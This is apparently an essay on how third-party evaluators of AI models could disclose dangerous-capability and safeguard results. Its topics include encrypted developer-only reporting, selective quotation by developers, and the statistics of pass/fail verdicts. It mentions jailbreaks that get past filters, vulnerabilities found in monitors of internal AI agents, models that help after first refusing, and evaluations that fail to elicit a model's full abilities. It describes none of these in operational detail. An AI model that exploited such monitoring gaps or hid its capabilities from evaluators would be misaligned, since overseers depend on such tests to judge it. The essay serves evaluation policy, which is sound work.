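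The advice on naming models is less consistent. The brief says evaluators should identify a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts could then help fix the problem. It also says they should not publish which model they tested if it has an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. Both rules apply to a released model with such a vulnerability, so an evaluator would have to decide whether outside experts are likely to fix the problem before attackers find it.

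The Forum suggests that private information about a vulnerability could be shared more widely once the problem is fixed, or after a preset time, such as 12 months. Waiting for a fix removes most of the hazard. Waiting a preset time may not, because the vulnerability could still be there after a year. But a deadline gives the developer a reason to fix the flaw, and without one, a developer could keep it secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

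### More openness about what a model cannot do

The brief also reports that "some experts" would disclose more when results are reassuring than when they are alarming. If a developer argues that its model is safe partly because it lacks a dangerous capability, these experts want more openness about every kind of information. If the results show that the model has crossed a capability threshold, the evaluator may publish little more than the overall risk level.

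This asymmetry fits the misuse argument quite well. A record of a model's failures doesn't help an attacker much. Outsiders most need to check claims of safety, because someone who wrongly believes that a model lacks a dangerous ability may release it, whereas someone who wrongly believes that it has one will take unnecessary precautions.

The overall verdict is a poor basis for deciding whether to publish details, though. Model B passed its test, so an evaluator following a rule based on the verdict would publish the details and reveal that B solves everything in categories 1 to 4. It would be better to apply the rule to each category separately and publish details only for categories 5 to 10, where B solved nothing. Even then, readers could guess why the evaluator had left out the other four. The evaluator could reduce this problem by deciding before the test which details to publish, but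 would lose some of the flexibility that made the asymmetry attractive.

The rule also shouldn't cover the text of the cases. Questions that a model failed this year still reveal the threat model, and next year's model might be able to answer them.

### "Anyone can test the model"

The first premise looks weak for any model that is already available. An attacker can ask the model their own questions, which may not be in the evaluator's test. They will also get current answers, while a published table may quickly go out of date. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models within weeks, the refusal rates of three had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. The attackers best able to do serious harm, such as state programmes, are also the best able to run their own tests, so on this view withholding results mostly keeps them from honest people.

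The strength of this objection depends on the model and the test. It doesn't apply to an unreleased model, because outsiders can't test it, but most attackers can't use that model either. The risk begins on release day. Third-party evaluators often work just before a launch, so a detailed table published on launch day would immediately give attackers what they would otherwise have to find out for themselves, perhaps while the developer was still fixing the weaknesses. This supports delaying publication more than it supports permanent secrecy.

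The objection is strongest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can privately run as many experiments as they like and may be able to remove the refusals altogether, so knowing which requests the model refuses is of little use to them. Yet *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* treats disclosure about open-weight models as especially risky because nobody can patch them centrally. Both points seem right. Publishing a weakness saves an attacker little work, but the information stays useful for as long as people keep copies of the model. Secrecy would at best delay attackers, and existing copies would not be fixed in the meantime.

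The objection fails for tests that attackers can't readily repeat. Marshall and colleagues describe studies of real-world uplift as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. They cite a randomised trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work relevant to virology. It found no statistically significant benefit overall, with signs of a benefit on some subtasks. If a future trial found a large benefit on particular subtasks, its breakdown by subtask would be very useful to an attacker, who could not get the same information by questioning a chatbot.

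### "Defenders need the same facts"

Case-by-case results would also save defenders time. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate AI search engines, defends publishing its measurements partly because they help defenders more than manipulators, who can already buy or observe the know-how. It adds that a commercial market in manipulation already exists, and that withholding the measurements would leave researchers, companies and policymakers unable to judge how serious the problem is. The study still holds back templates and tools that would make manipulation easier, so it separates measurements from methods much as the MLCommons policy does.

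Bowen and colleagues found that the results companies report are often too vague to inform policy. To fix this, they propose mandatory disclosure to approved government bodies, which wouldn't require making everything public.

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) made a much broader case for openness. Christiano, who had supported the creation of the evaluation team ARC Evals, argued that underestimating AI is one of the easiest ways for precautions to fail, because developers will invest too little in security and governments will respond too late. He wanted evaluators to share test tasks, results for particular AI agents and discussions of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. He accepted that this could speed up AI progress, but made a "wild guess" that the benefits were five to ten times larger than the harm from faster progress.

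His estimate doesn't settle the question of misuse, because he was thinking mostly about the risk of AI systems taking over, and the downside he weighed was faster progress, not help for attackers. He also argued that sharing information mainly informs people outside the field, since those who build AI already have a good sense of what it can do. That is reassuring if the worry is that AI companies will move faster, but it works against publication if the worry is misuse, because a novice attacker is also outside the field.

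His main point still applies. A government that doesn't know a model can help with category 4 will not prepare for it, and as Christiano says of takeover risk, no default option is safe. But defenders may not need the facts to be public if the model is unreleased. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a model with offensive hacking abilities, so they could find exposed systems and strengthen their defences before its wider release. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. Private disclosure can work, but someone has to arrange it and know in advance who the defenders are.

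Private warnings are harder to arrange for open-weight models. When many organisations run their own copies, no list of trusted contacts will include everyone who needs a warning, so there is a stronger case for publishing at least the existence and severity of a weakness. If a test is too expensive for attackers to repeat, most defenders can't afford to repeat it either, and withholding the case-by-case results deprives both groups of the information. Sharing those results with a few capable defenders is therefore more valuable than it would be for a test that anyone could run in an afternoon.

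### "Secrecy can hide weak tests"

When evaluators say their questions are too dangerous to publish, they can hide badly written ones, whether or not they mean to, because readers can't check them. Outsiders learned of FrontierMath's many errors only because its owner announced them, and there is no reason to think writers of secret biology questions make fewer mistakes. The organisations that set the rules for disclosure also have an interest in what stays private. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers reflect the preliminary thinking of its member companies, and some of the information the tiers keep private would embarrass those companies.

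Some partial remedies don't require publishing anything hazardous. SecureBio, for example, says it withholds material that falls within BioTIER's refusal set or that it judges too sensitive after consulting academics, civil society and governments. It also says whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. Publishing these criteria at least stops an evaluator from calling anything it wants to hide an "infohazard". But readers still have to take the evaluator's word that the hidden part supports the conclusion.

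The objection is strongest for unreleased models and costly tests, because outsiders can't run their own test to see whether they get a similar result. It is weakest for open-weight models, because an outsider who distrusts a published score can write new questions and try them on the model, although they still can't find out what was wrong with the old ones.

This seems the strongest of the three objections to withholding everything. The first shows that secrecy sometimes achieves little, and private disclosure can answer part of the second. But if a weak test wrongly clears a dangerous model, keeping the test secret makes the error harder to discover, and the resulting harm could be much greater than any harm a category table would help an attacker do.

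### Evidence that published results have aided misuse

There is very little evidence about this risk, so any numerical estimate of it is a guess. Neither the Frontier Model Forum's brief nor the discussion of hazards in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* gives an example of someone who used published evaluation results to cause harm. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that publishing is safe, because attackers rarely explain how they chose their tools and evaluators have published few detailed results in dangerous domains.

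In the closest thing to a documented case, a published description of a test for a dangerous capability helped prompt someone to build the kind of system the test was about, though this involved no misuse. ARC Evals, the evaluation team Christiano had supported, tested whether early language models could act autonomously, and OpenAI described some of this work in its report on GPT-4. Toran Bruce Richards then created Auto-GPT, a program that has a language model pursue a goal through a series of steps, and told ARC Evals that the description had inspired him.

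The episode is limited evidence for the misuse argument. Richards built a tool that many people wanted and did not set out to harm anyone. ARC Evals thought a similar project would probably have emerged soon anyway, partly because another agent framework, LangChain, had already developed independently. The inspiration also came from a short prose description, not a table of results. The episode is therefore evidence that evaluations can draw attention to a possibility, but not that case-level results add to the danger.

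ARC Evals mentioned Auto-GPT when it explained what it had left out of its 2023 report. It had removed complete transcripts of the agents' runs and the more detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses. Its best guess was that a fuller report would have reduced risk overall, and that most of the relevant people would have approved. But some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns, and there had been little public debate, so it "decided to err on the side of caution for the time being". It invited safety researchers to ask for the missing material, planned to share some of it with AI companies and policymakers, and said it might publish more later. This was reasonable given the uncertainty, since an evaluator can't take back a transcript after publishing it.

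### The H5N1 papers

Biologists had a similar argument about experiments a decade earlier. In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team had done similar work, and the two groups submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but it did not spread between humans.

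US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which had no legal power over publication, to review the papers. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) recounts that in the board's only previous case, in 2005, it quickly supported publishing work on the 1918 flu virus. In December 2011, it voted unanimously that the journals should publish the new papers only if key information needed to repeat the experiments was removed. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. Authorised researchers were to receive all the details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

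The plan failed within months. Twenty-two scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication at a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012. The board then examined revised manuscripts with more information about how the viruses spread, and reversed its recommendation. Its members now thought the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in full on 2 May.

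The comparison with AI evaluations is imperfect because the sensitive part of the flu papers was the method, which corresponds more to elicitation techniques and successful jailbreaks than to a table of grades. An evaluator can leave out those techniques and jailbreaks and still publish a useful score. But the dispute shows that expert judgements of an information hazard can be unstable, since a unanimous board changed its mind within a few months after seeing more data. It also shows that redaction does little about an attention hazard once the main finding is out, as it was after Fouchier's talk in Malta.

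Berns's explanation is the most useful part for evaluators because it shows that the board's compromise depended on a system for giving the full papers to the right people, which nobody had built. SecureBio already has a small system of this kind, through which developers and verified biosecurity researchers can apply for access to BioTIER. An evaluator that wants to publish a redacted report should decide who will handle requests for the full version, and how they will judge who qualifies, before it removes anything.

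## How can results be kept so that only the developer can query them?

An evaluator that gives its detailed results only to the developer already knows who should receive them, which avoids one problem that defeated the H5N1 compromise. It still has to deliver the results so that nobody else can read them, and decide what to keep for itself. No evaluator seems to have publicly described encrypting each case for the developer, but standard cryptographic methods would be enough to do it.

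### One key for each case

The design combines two kinds of encryption. Ordinary encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a file. In public-key encryption, the developer creates a pair of keys. It shares the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the private key, which is the only one that can decrypt the message. Public-key encryption suits short messages, so engineers usually encrypt the file with an ordinary key and then encrypt that key with the public key.

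For a test of 100 cases, the process could work like this:

1. The developer creates a key pair for this evaluation and sends the public key to the evaluator. The evaluator confirms through a separate channel that the key is genuine, so that it doesn't lock the results for an impostor.
2. The evaluator runs and grades the cases. It writes a record for each one, with the category, the model's output, the grade and the type of failure, such as a refusal or a wrong answer.
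3. The evaluator's software signs each record, so that the developer can detect tampering. It then encrypts the record with a new random key, called a data key.
4. The software encrypts each data key with the developer's public key and deletes the unencrypted version.
5. The evaluator makes an index of case numbers, categories and outcomes, encrypts it for the developer in the same way, and puts everything on a server.
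6. The developer opens the index, chooses cases by number, category or failure type, and requests them. The server logs the request and sends the encrypted records with their encrypted data keys. The developer unlocks them on its own computers.
7. The evaluator keeps or destroys its own unencrypted copy, as the two sides agreed beforehand.

The index is necessary because the server can't search records it can't read. For model B from the earlier example, the index would show 40 solved cases, all in categories 1 to 4, and the developer could request just those 40 records. Separate keys are more complicated than a single key for the whole file, but they let a member of the developer's staff open ten records without being able to read the other 90.

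The log shows which records the developer took and when, but not what it did with them. The developer could request all 100 on the first day and search its copies later, and the server would not log those searches.

| Stage | Who can read what |
|---|---|
| The model answers a case | The developer's systems process the question and answer in plain text, and the evaluator receives the answer |
| The evaluator grades the answers | Only the evaluator has the grades |
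| The encrypted records are on the server | The server's operator sees file sizes and requests; the evaluator can read its original copy |
| The developer opens a record | The developer has that record in plain text, and the evaluator still has its copy |
| The evaluator destroys its copy | Only the developer can read the records |

The developer may already have much of the record before the evaluator encrypts anything. OpenAI provides "zero-data retention where needed", according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), but a developer that made no such promise could store the model's answers and grade them itself.

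Destroying the evaluator's copy of the results leaves one less place to steal them from, but it also stops the evaluator from correcting its own mistakes. SecureBio publishes corrections when it finds errors in its reports, which it could hardly do without its records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations in which outsiders work inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. It lists escrow, in which a third party holds the evaluator's notes, as one possible arrangement, and warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's records could undermine the evaluator's independence. For most evaluations it seems better for the evaluator to keep an encrypted copy under its own key, stored offline.

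### Opening records or asking questions about them

A query service would give the developer less. The developer would send a query, such as how many cases the model solved in each category, and the service would calculate the answer from records the developer never receives. It would return only the kinds of answer both sides had agreed to allow. For model B, it would return the score in each category without revealing any test questions or grading rules.

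OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has run similar services with the roles reversed, so that outsiders query a company's data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial with the video platform Dailymotion. Researchers wrote their analysis code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code before letting it run on the real data. Without seeing the real data, the researchers learned that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

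In a similar trial, an evaluator searched the training data of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. The search flagged about 60 documents, and EleutherAI inspected them before giving the evaluator a summary. In lab-private reporting, the evaluator would hold the data, as EleutherAI did, and the developer would search it.

Such a service has to read the records to calculate an answer, so the evaluator can't destroy every readable copy unless it hands the work to another host or to a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor. Searches can also miss relevant records. EleutherAI reports that a search for "influenza" found 57% of the documents it should have. A developer searching results by failure type could similarly miss the GPT-5.5 runs that opened with a refusal and then helped, if the evaluator had labelled them as refusals.

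Answers on the agreed list can together reveal the grade for a single case. If the service says how many cases the model solved in category 4, and then how many it solved there excluding case 37, the developer can subtract to find the grade for case 37. The service would have to refuse some combinations of questions, partly to stop the developer from tuning its model to the test.

The best choice depends on what the developer needs to do. After a capability evaluation, counts by category may be enough to decide where the model needs stronger safeguards. After a safeguard evaluation, the developer needs to see the prompts that got through, because it can't repair a filter using only a count. But the evaluator may want to keep those prompts secret for reuse. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses the term "privacy problem"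 for cases where one side needs information that the other wants to keep private. A reasonable compromise would be for the evaluator to release the prompts that got through, write replacements, and answer only approved questions about the rest.

SecureBio reports only summary statistics, which is stricter than either design, and it also withholds the solutions and scoring information for its private tests. This resembles a query service that permits very few answers.

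### What evaluators use now

In the closest documented use of encryption, the evaluator, not the developer, held the keys. In a pilot that Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August, Google DeepMind let outsiders test its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model on unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a third-party evaluator, encrypted and decrypted the prompts and outputs and graded the outputs. The aim was to hide the questions from the developer, whereas lab-private reporting hides the results from everyone but the developer.

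The pilot's software lets the two sides choose whether one or both of them receive the result, so they could have sent it only to the developer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) found in *Double Blind Evals* that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the extra computing. The same would probably be true of encrypted results, since the encryption is routine and the two sides would still have to agree on who may run which queries.

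Current practice seems to rely mostly on contracts, access controls and secure file sharing. OpenAI's sample contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models, and evaluators' work based on them, as confidential. The Frontier Model Forum expects outside assessors to follow data-handling protocols, sign confidentiality agreements and control who has access. ISED suggests that results documenting jailbreak methods "could be securely transmitted" to developers or government institutions, but doesn't say how. Ordinary secure file sharing encrypts files in transit, but the evaluator, and often the company hosting the files, can still read them.

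An evaluator can also work on the developer's premises. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an October 2026 arrangement that gives six METR employees Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. An evaluator working this way can leave sensitive records on the developer's computers, where they are about as safe from outsiders as the developer's other secrets, but the evaluator may have no copy of its own.

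### What encryption cannot prevent

Encryption protects the results from someone who breaks into the server, intercepts the files or works for the hosting company. Once the developer's staff have opened a record, though, encryption can't stop them from forwarding it, pasting it into a chat or leaving it in a shared folder. It also can't ensure that they act on the results.

Encryption also can't make the evaluator's staff forget what they saw. Someone who graded model B's 100 cases might forget most of the transcripts but would easily remember that the model solved everything in categories 1 to 4, which may be the most useful fact for an attacker. Only contracts and trust can deal with this. Charnock and colleagues suggest, among other measures, a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they assessed or one of its competitors.

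A thief who steals the developer's private key and copies the encrypted records can read all of them, even if the developer later replaces the key. Using a new key pair for each evaluation limits the loss from a stolen key to one set of results. If the developer loses its private key after the evaluator has destroyed its own copy of the results, nobody can read them.

Courts can order people to hand over records they can read. An evaluator with no readable copy and no key has little to hand over, but a court could still order the developer to produce the results. Destroying records may be illegal once a legal demand has been made or is likely. One of OpenAI's sample contracts allows disclosures that a court requires, if the disclosing party tries to limit what becomes public and lets the other party take part in the proceedings. This limit on secrecy may sometimes benefit the public. If a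 flaw later contributed to serious harm, a court might be the only outsider able to find out whether the developer knew about it, and the query log would show when the developer's staff had requested the record.

### Repair before disclosure

Developer-only results are useful mainly because the developer can fix a specific weakness before others learn of it. Suppose a safeguard evaluation finds that model B refuses harmful requests in every category except category 4. The developer retrieves the category 4 prompts that got through, works out what its filter missed and fixes the filter. The evaluator then tests the model again with new category 4 prompts, because the developer might have blocked only the prompts it saw.

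An evaluator can give a developer time for repairs by sharing its findings privately before publishing a report. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the work uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and METR shared its full private findings with relevant Anthropic staff before publishing its report. In lab-private reporting, by contrast, the case-level results stay private even after the repair unless the two sides agree otherwise.

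Companies other than the developer may also need to act on an evaluation's results. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where the security researcher Nicholas Carlini pointed out that a flaw in a model can affect every company that builds products on it. He said that testers of ordinary computer systems have rules about whom to tell and when, but AI researchers did not. If an evaluator encrypts results only for the developer, those companies depend on the developer to warn them. The evaluator could avoid this by also encrypting the relevant data keys for a few of them, though each extra recipient could leak the results.

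When only the developer can query the results, outsiders can't tell whether it has repaired anything. The developer has reasons to delay repairs, since a stricter filter may annoy customers by refusing harmless requests, and postponing a launch is expensive. The evaluator could use the query log to spot obvious neglect. If nobody had requested the category 4 records after two months, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect that the flaw was still there. But a request isn't evidence of a repair, so the evaluator would still have to retest the model.

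Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators recommend deadlines for repairs and later assess whether the developer has addressed their concerns. They also want the developer to publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it will adopt and how. Both ideas could work with developer-only results if the public version left out the details of the flaws. For example, it could state that the developer had fixed three of four serious problems and that the evaluator had confirmed the fixes, which would give an attacker very little useful information.

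### Selective quotation

When only the developer can see the full results, it can choose which parts the public hears. Model B's developer could announce that an independent evaluator had found that the model "solved none of the tasks in six dangerous categories". That would be true, but readers would not know that the model had solved every task in four other categories. The evaluator might not be free to correct the impression. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the evaluator had also destroyed its copy of the results, it would have no records to support a correction.

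A developer can also choose which whole evaluations to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which an AI company privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. The same could happen with safety tests. Suppose a model is so close to a threshold that it has a 50% chance of passing any one evaluation. A developer that commissions five independent evaluations has about a 97% chance of getting at least one pass. If the other results stay private, the public will hear only about the pass.

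Publishing a few facts about each evaluation would limit selective quoting by the developer without revealing any test case. The public could be told that the test took place, what it covered, when it happened and whether the developer responded. The notice for model B might record that in March an outside evaluator tested a pre-release version, with its safeguards switched off, on 100 cases in ten categories, and that the developer received the results on 20 March and replied on 10 April. Anyone who read this alongside the developer's announcement would wonder about the four categories the announcement left out. If every evaluation produced such a notice, people could also see if the developer had commissioned five tests and quoted only one.

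The notice should name the evaluator too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives Google DeepMind as an example of a company that often mentions third-party assessments without naming the assessors. Readers can't ask an unnamed evaluator whether a quotation is fair. Ideally, the evaluator would publish the notice, under an agreement made before the test, so that the developer can't cancel it after a bad result. SecureBio already publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

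Other industries also announce reviews but keep the details private. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares this approach with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two well-known information security auditing frameworks whose audit reports can be kept confidential and shared only under non-disclosure agreements. The comparison is only partly reassuring because customers can look up what those audits cover, whereas AI safety evaluations have no common standard, so announcing one conveys much less.

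Charnock and colleagues warn that such a statement could create a false sense of security if people took it as evidence that the developer's practices were adequate. "The developer responded" could mislead in the same way, because even a brief email counts as a response. Publishing whether the evaluator retested the model and whether the problem remained would be more informative. But if the model is already public, announcing that a serious problem remains would tell attackers that there is something to find, so the evaluator might have to publish only the date of the response until the developer has fixed the problem.

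## What does a bare pass or fail tell the public?

A public notice about a private evaluation could also include the verdict. In blinded pass/fail reporting, readers get only the verdict, and simple probability is enough to work out how much they can learn from it.

### How often a threshold gives the wrong verdict

In the earlier example, a capability evaluation has 100 cases, and the evaluator fails any model that solves 50 or more. Those 100 cases are a sample of all the cases the evaluator could have written. Readers care about the model's true solve rate, which is the share of that much larger set it would solve. A model is "over the line" if its true rate is 50% or more.

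A model's score will usually be a few points above or below its true rate. A model with a true rate of 45% should pass, but it has about an 18% chance of solving 50 or more of the 100 cases and failing. A model with a true rate of 55% should fail, but it has about a 13% chance of solving 49 or fewer and passing. The first error is more likely because a score of exactly 50 counts as a fail, so the 45% model gets the wrong result if it solves five more cases than expected, while the 55% model has to solve six fewer.

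These figures come from the binomial distribution, which assumes that the model has the same chance of solving each case and that the cases are independent. The errors change a lot with the design of the test:

| Test | 45% model wrongly fails | 55% model wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent cases, fail at 50 | 18% | 13% |
| 100 independent cases, fail at 45 | 54% | 2% |
| 400 independent cases, fail at 200 | 2.5% | 2% |
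| 100 cases in ten all-or-nothing categories, fail at 50 | 50% | 26% |

Lowering the bar to 45 nearly eliminates wrong passes, but more than half of the models with a true rate of 45% then fail. Running four times as many cases reduces both errors, though an evaluator who has a model for only four days may not have time. The last row applies to models like model B, which solve either all the cases in a category or none, so testing them on 100 cases gives only as much information as ten independent cases would.

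Most errors happen near the threshold. A model with a true rate of 60% passes only about 2% of the time, while one at exactly 50% passes about 46%. This makes wrong passes a little less alarming, since a model just over the threshold is probably not much more dangerous than one just under it.

### What a pass does to the odds

Readers usually need to know how likely a model that passed is to be over the line. Calculating this with Bayes' rule requires a starting estimate of how common models over the line are. Suppose 30% of models are over the line, all with a true rate of 55%, and the other 70% all have a true rate of 45%.

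Out of 1,000 models, 300 would be over the line, and about 40 of them would pass by luck. Of the 700 under the line, about 572 would pass. About 40 of the 612 passing models would therefore be over the line. A bare pass is useful information because it lowers the chance that a model is over the line from 30% to about 7%. A fail raises that chance to about 67%.

How much a pass should reassure the public depends heavily on how likely the model seemed to be over the line before the test. If only 10% of models were over the line, a pass would lower the chance that this one is to about 2%. If 60% were, the chance after a pass would still be about 20%. Nobody knows the right starting figure for a new model in a dangerous domain, and it probably rises with each generation, so the same pass should reassure readers less each year.

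Now suppose the developer is allowed to commission three independent runs, each with new cases, and publish only the best. A model over the line has about a 35% chance of passing at least once, and a model under the line is almost certain to. After a published pass, there is about a 13% chance that the model is over the line, nearly double the figure for a single run.

Even 13% is the right answer only for readers who know that the developer had three tries and don't know how the other two went. The hidden results can matter far more than the published one:

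| What the reader knows | Chance that the model is over the line |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| One run, which it passed | 7% |
| One run, which it failed | 67% |
| Three runs, at least one pass | 13% |
| Three runs, all passes | 0.2% |
| Three runs, two passes | 5% |
| Three runs, one pass | 61% |

A developer with one pass and two fails could truthfully announce that its model had passed an independent evaluation. A reader who assumed there was only one run would put the chance of danger at 7%, but the full record supports 61%.

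Credit ratings have a similar problem. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of economic research, describes how companies can shop around among rating agencies and disclose only the ratings they like, so that the published ratings are too favourable even if every agency's own estimates are unbiased. Shopping is a bigger problem when outsiders can't see who applied for a rating. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement to stop AI companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. In the example above, disclosing the number of runs and their verdicts would be enough to correct the reader's estimate, without publishing any scores.

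### A pass is weaker evidence than a fail

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the test brought out everything the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can't establish this. An evaluation gives a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound, because a model that fails a task might still succeed with further training, better software or a new way of prompting.

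Failing to elicit a model's full ability can matter more than bad luck with the cases. Suppose that, for this reason, half of the 300 models over the line perform as if their true rate were 45%. About 123 of those 150 would pass, along with about 20 of the other 150. A model that passed would then have about a 20% chance of being over the line, instead of 7%. Even an unlimited number of cases would lower that chance only to about 18%, because the test would measure the misleading 45% precisely and pass all 150 of those models.

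Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse, because an evaluator trying to rule it out needs to find only what human attackers could find, which may be less than the model's full ability. A pass could be good evidence if the evaluator were better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, perhaps because the evaluator had a version of the model without refusals that nobody else could get. But they think current evaluations are extremely likely to miss important threats or fail to elicit everything a model can do. They also point out that attackers who have a model's weights are on essentially the same footing as evaluators.

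The effort behind a pass can vary a lot even within one organisation. The AI Security Institute describes three tiers of testing. The first is automated, takes a few days and gives low confidence that the results reflect the model's most advanced abilities. The second adds manual work and takes one to two weeks. The third can include full testing by experts and trials with human participants, and takes several weeks. Worrying results in one tier trigger the next, so a model that looks harmless in the first tier may never reach the others. The institute considers it an open question how often the lower tiers miss something that the higher ones would catch. If it published only "pass", readers would not know which tier the model had reached.

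### What has to accompany a verdict

A verdict without any context leaves too many explanations open. At a minimum, readers need the following:

| Information | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The threshold | The bar may be impossible to reach, as Anthropic's bar of 125% might have been |
| The version tested | The developer may have changed the model after the test |
| Whether safeguards were on | A capable model can pass a capability evaluation by refusing |
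| The effort spent on elicitation | A pass may reflect a few days of automated testing |
| The number of attempts at each case | A model that solves 45% of cases in one attempt may solve far more in three |
| The number of evaluations | One pass may hide two fails |
| Who set the bar, and when | A developer that sets the bar after seeing the score can make sure the model passes |

The number of attempts an evaluator allows can by itself decide whether a model passes. If a model has a 45% chance of solving a case on each independent attempt, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts. The model would probably pass if the evaluator allowed one attempt, but would seem certain to fail if the evaluator allowed three and counted any success. Which rule is better depends on the threat. An attacker who can quickly check each answer can keep trying, so the higher figure is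 more realistic for them.

Barnett and Thiergart describe cybersecurity tests in which better elicitation raised a model's score from 5% to 100%. New software alone brought the score to 71% on a single attempt, and repeated attempts accounted for the rest. A reader who knew about the software but not the number of attempts could not have interpreted the final score.

All of this could fit in a short paragraph. An evaluator might report that in March it tested the version of the model intended for launch, with refusals removed, and that the model passed because it solved fewer than 50 of 100 cases, with three attempts at each. The report could add that the evaluator spent 200 hours on elicitation and set the pass threshold before the test, and that the developer had commissioned no other evaluation on the subject. This would keep most of the secrecy of blinded pass/fail reporting, because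 readers would not learn the exact score or see any of the cases.

Publishing the threshold has a drawback, since a developer could aim for a score just under it. Bank regulators face a related choice when they run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a crisis. Leitner and Williams find that banks may game the test if regulators reveal the model behind it, but that secrecy can discourage banks from making worthwhile investments. For AI evaluations, it seems better to publish the threshold and keep the test cases secret, because nobody can interpret a pass without knowing the threshold.

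A verdict also needs a date, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings include the conditions under which they remain valid, and that they lapse automatically once an important assumption stops being true. For example, a pass for a model without internet access would lapse when the developer added a search tool. Without such a rule, a developer could keep quoting the pass for as long as it sold the product.

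Even a verdict with all of this context would fall short of certification. The AI Security Institute judged the science too young for that, probably in 2024, since it was describing its first year of work and had begun building its team in November 2023. More recent thinking is similar. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, proposes four levels of assurance and describes the lowest as the best current practice. At that level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover one particular system. Only at the top level could they rule out significant deception by the company, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

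### Two coarse reports in use

Some AI results already reach the public as grades instead of scores. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, has five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". In its first version, "Excellent" meant that fewer than 0.1% of a model's responses broke the benchmark's rules. The lower grades compared the model with a reference system, and "Good" meant between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference. Two models could both be "Good" even if one broke the rules three times as often as the other. Readers also needed to know how the reference system performed to judge whether a "Good" model was acceptable.

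Five grades are still much more informative than two. A reader can see that one model is better than another, and a developer with a "Fair" model has a reason to improve it even if it cannot reach "Excellent". Under a single pass mark, developers far below or safely above it gain little from a modest improvement.

Developers report dangerous capabilities more coarsely. In September 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher CB-2 threshold. This tells readers which of three bands the model is in, but not whether it barely reached CB-1 or came close to CB-2, which would help in planning for the next model.

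The two halves of such a statement also deserve different amounts of trust. A company has little reason to exaggerate when it announces that its model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. The claim that the model has not reached the next threshold is a pass and has the same weaknesses as any other pass, so its value depends on how hard the testers tried. It is also the conclusion of the company that sells the model, even if outside evaluators supplied some of the evidence.

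### When the verdict helps an attacker

Blinded pass/fail reporting hides nearly everything an attacker could use from a results table, but it still reveals the verdict. In the example above, a published fail raises the chance that the model is over the threshold from 30% to 67%. If the test was about biological weapons, the evaluator has told everyone that this model is worth trying for that purpose. If the test was of safeguards, everyone learns that somebody has found a way past them.

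The evaluator could try to avoid this by publishing only passes. But if everyone knows that it tests every model and always publishes passes, a model without a published pass must have failed, and its chance of being over the line is again 67%. If the evaluator instead tests a random half of all models, a model without a published pass has about a 40% chance of being over the line. The policy therefore protects a dangerous model only while some models go untested, and it will stop working as third-party evaluation becomes normal.

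A fixed delay would work better. The evaluator could publish every verdict, pass or fail, three months after the test. Silence during those months would reveal nothing about the result, and the developer could use the time to strengthen its safeguards. But the public would also learn nothing during those months, which may include the launch.

An evaluator could also be less specific about what the verdict covers, for example by giving one verdict for several domains. An attacker would learn less from a fail, but so would a hospital or government that needed to know what to prepare for.

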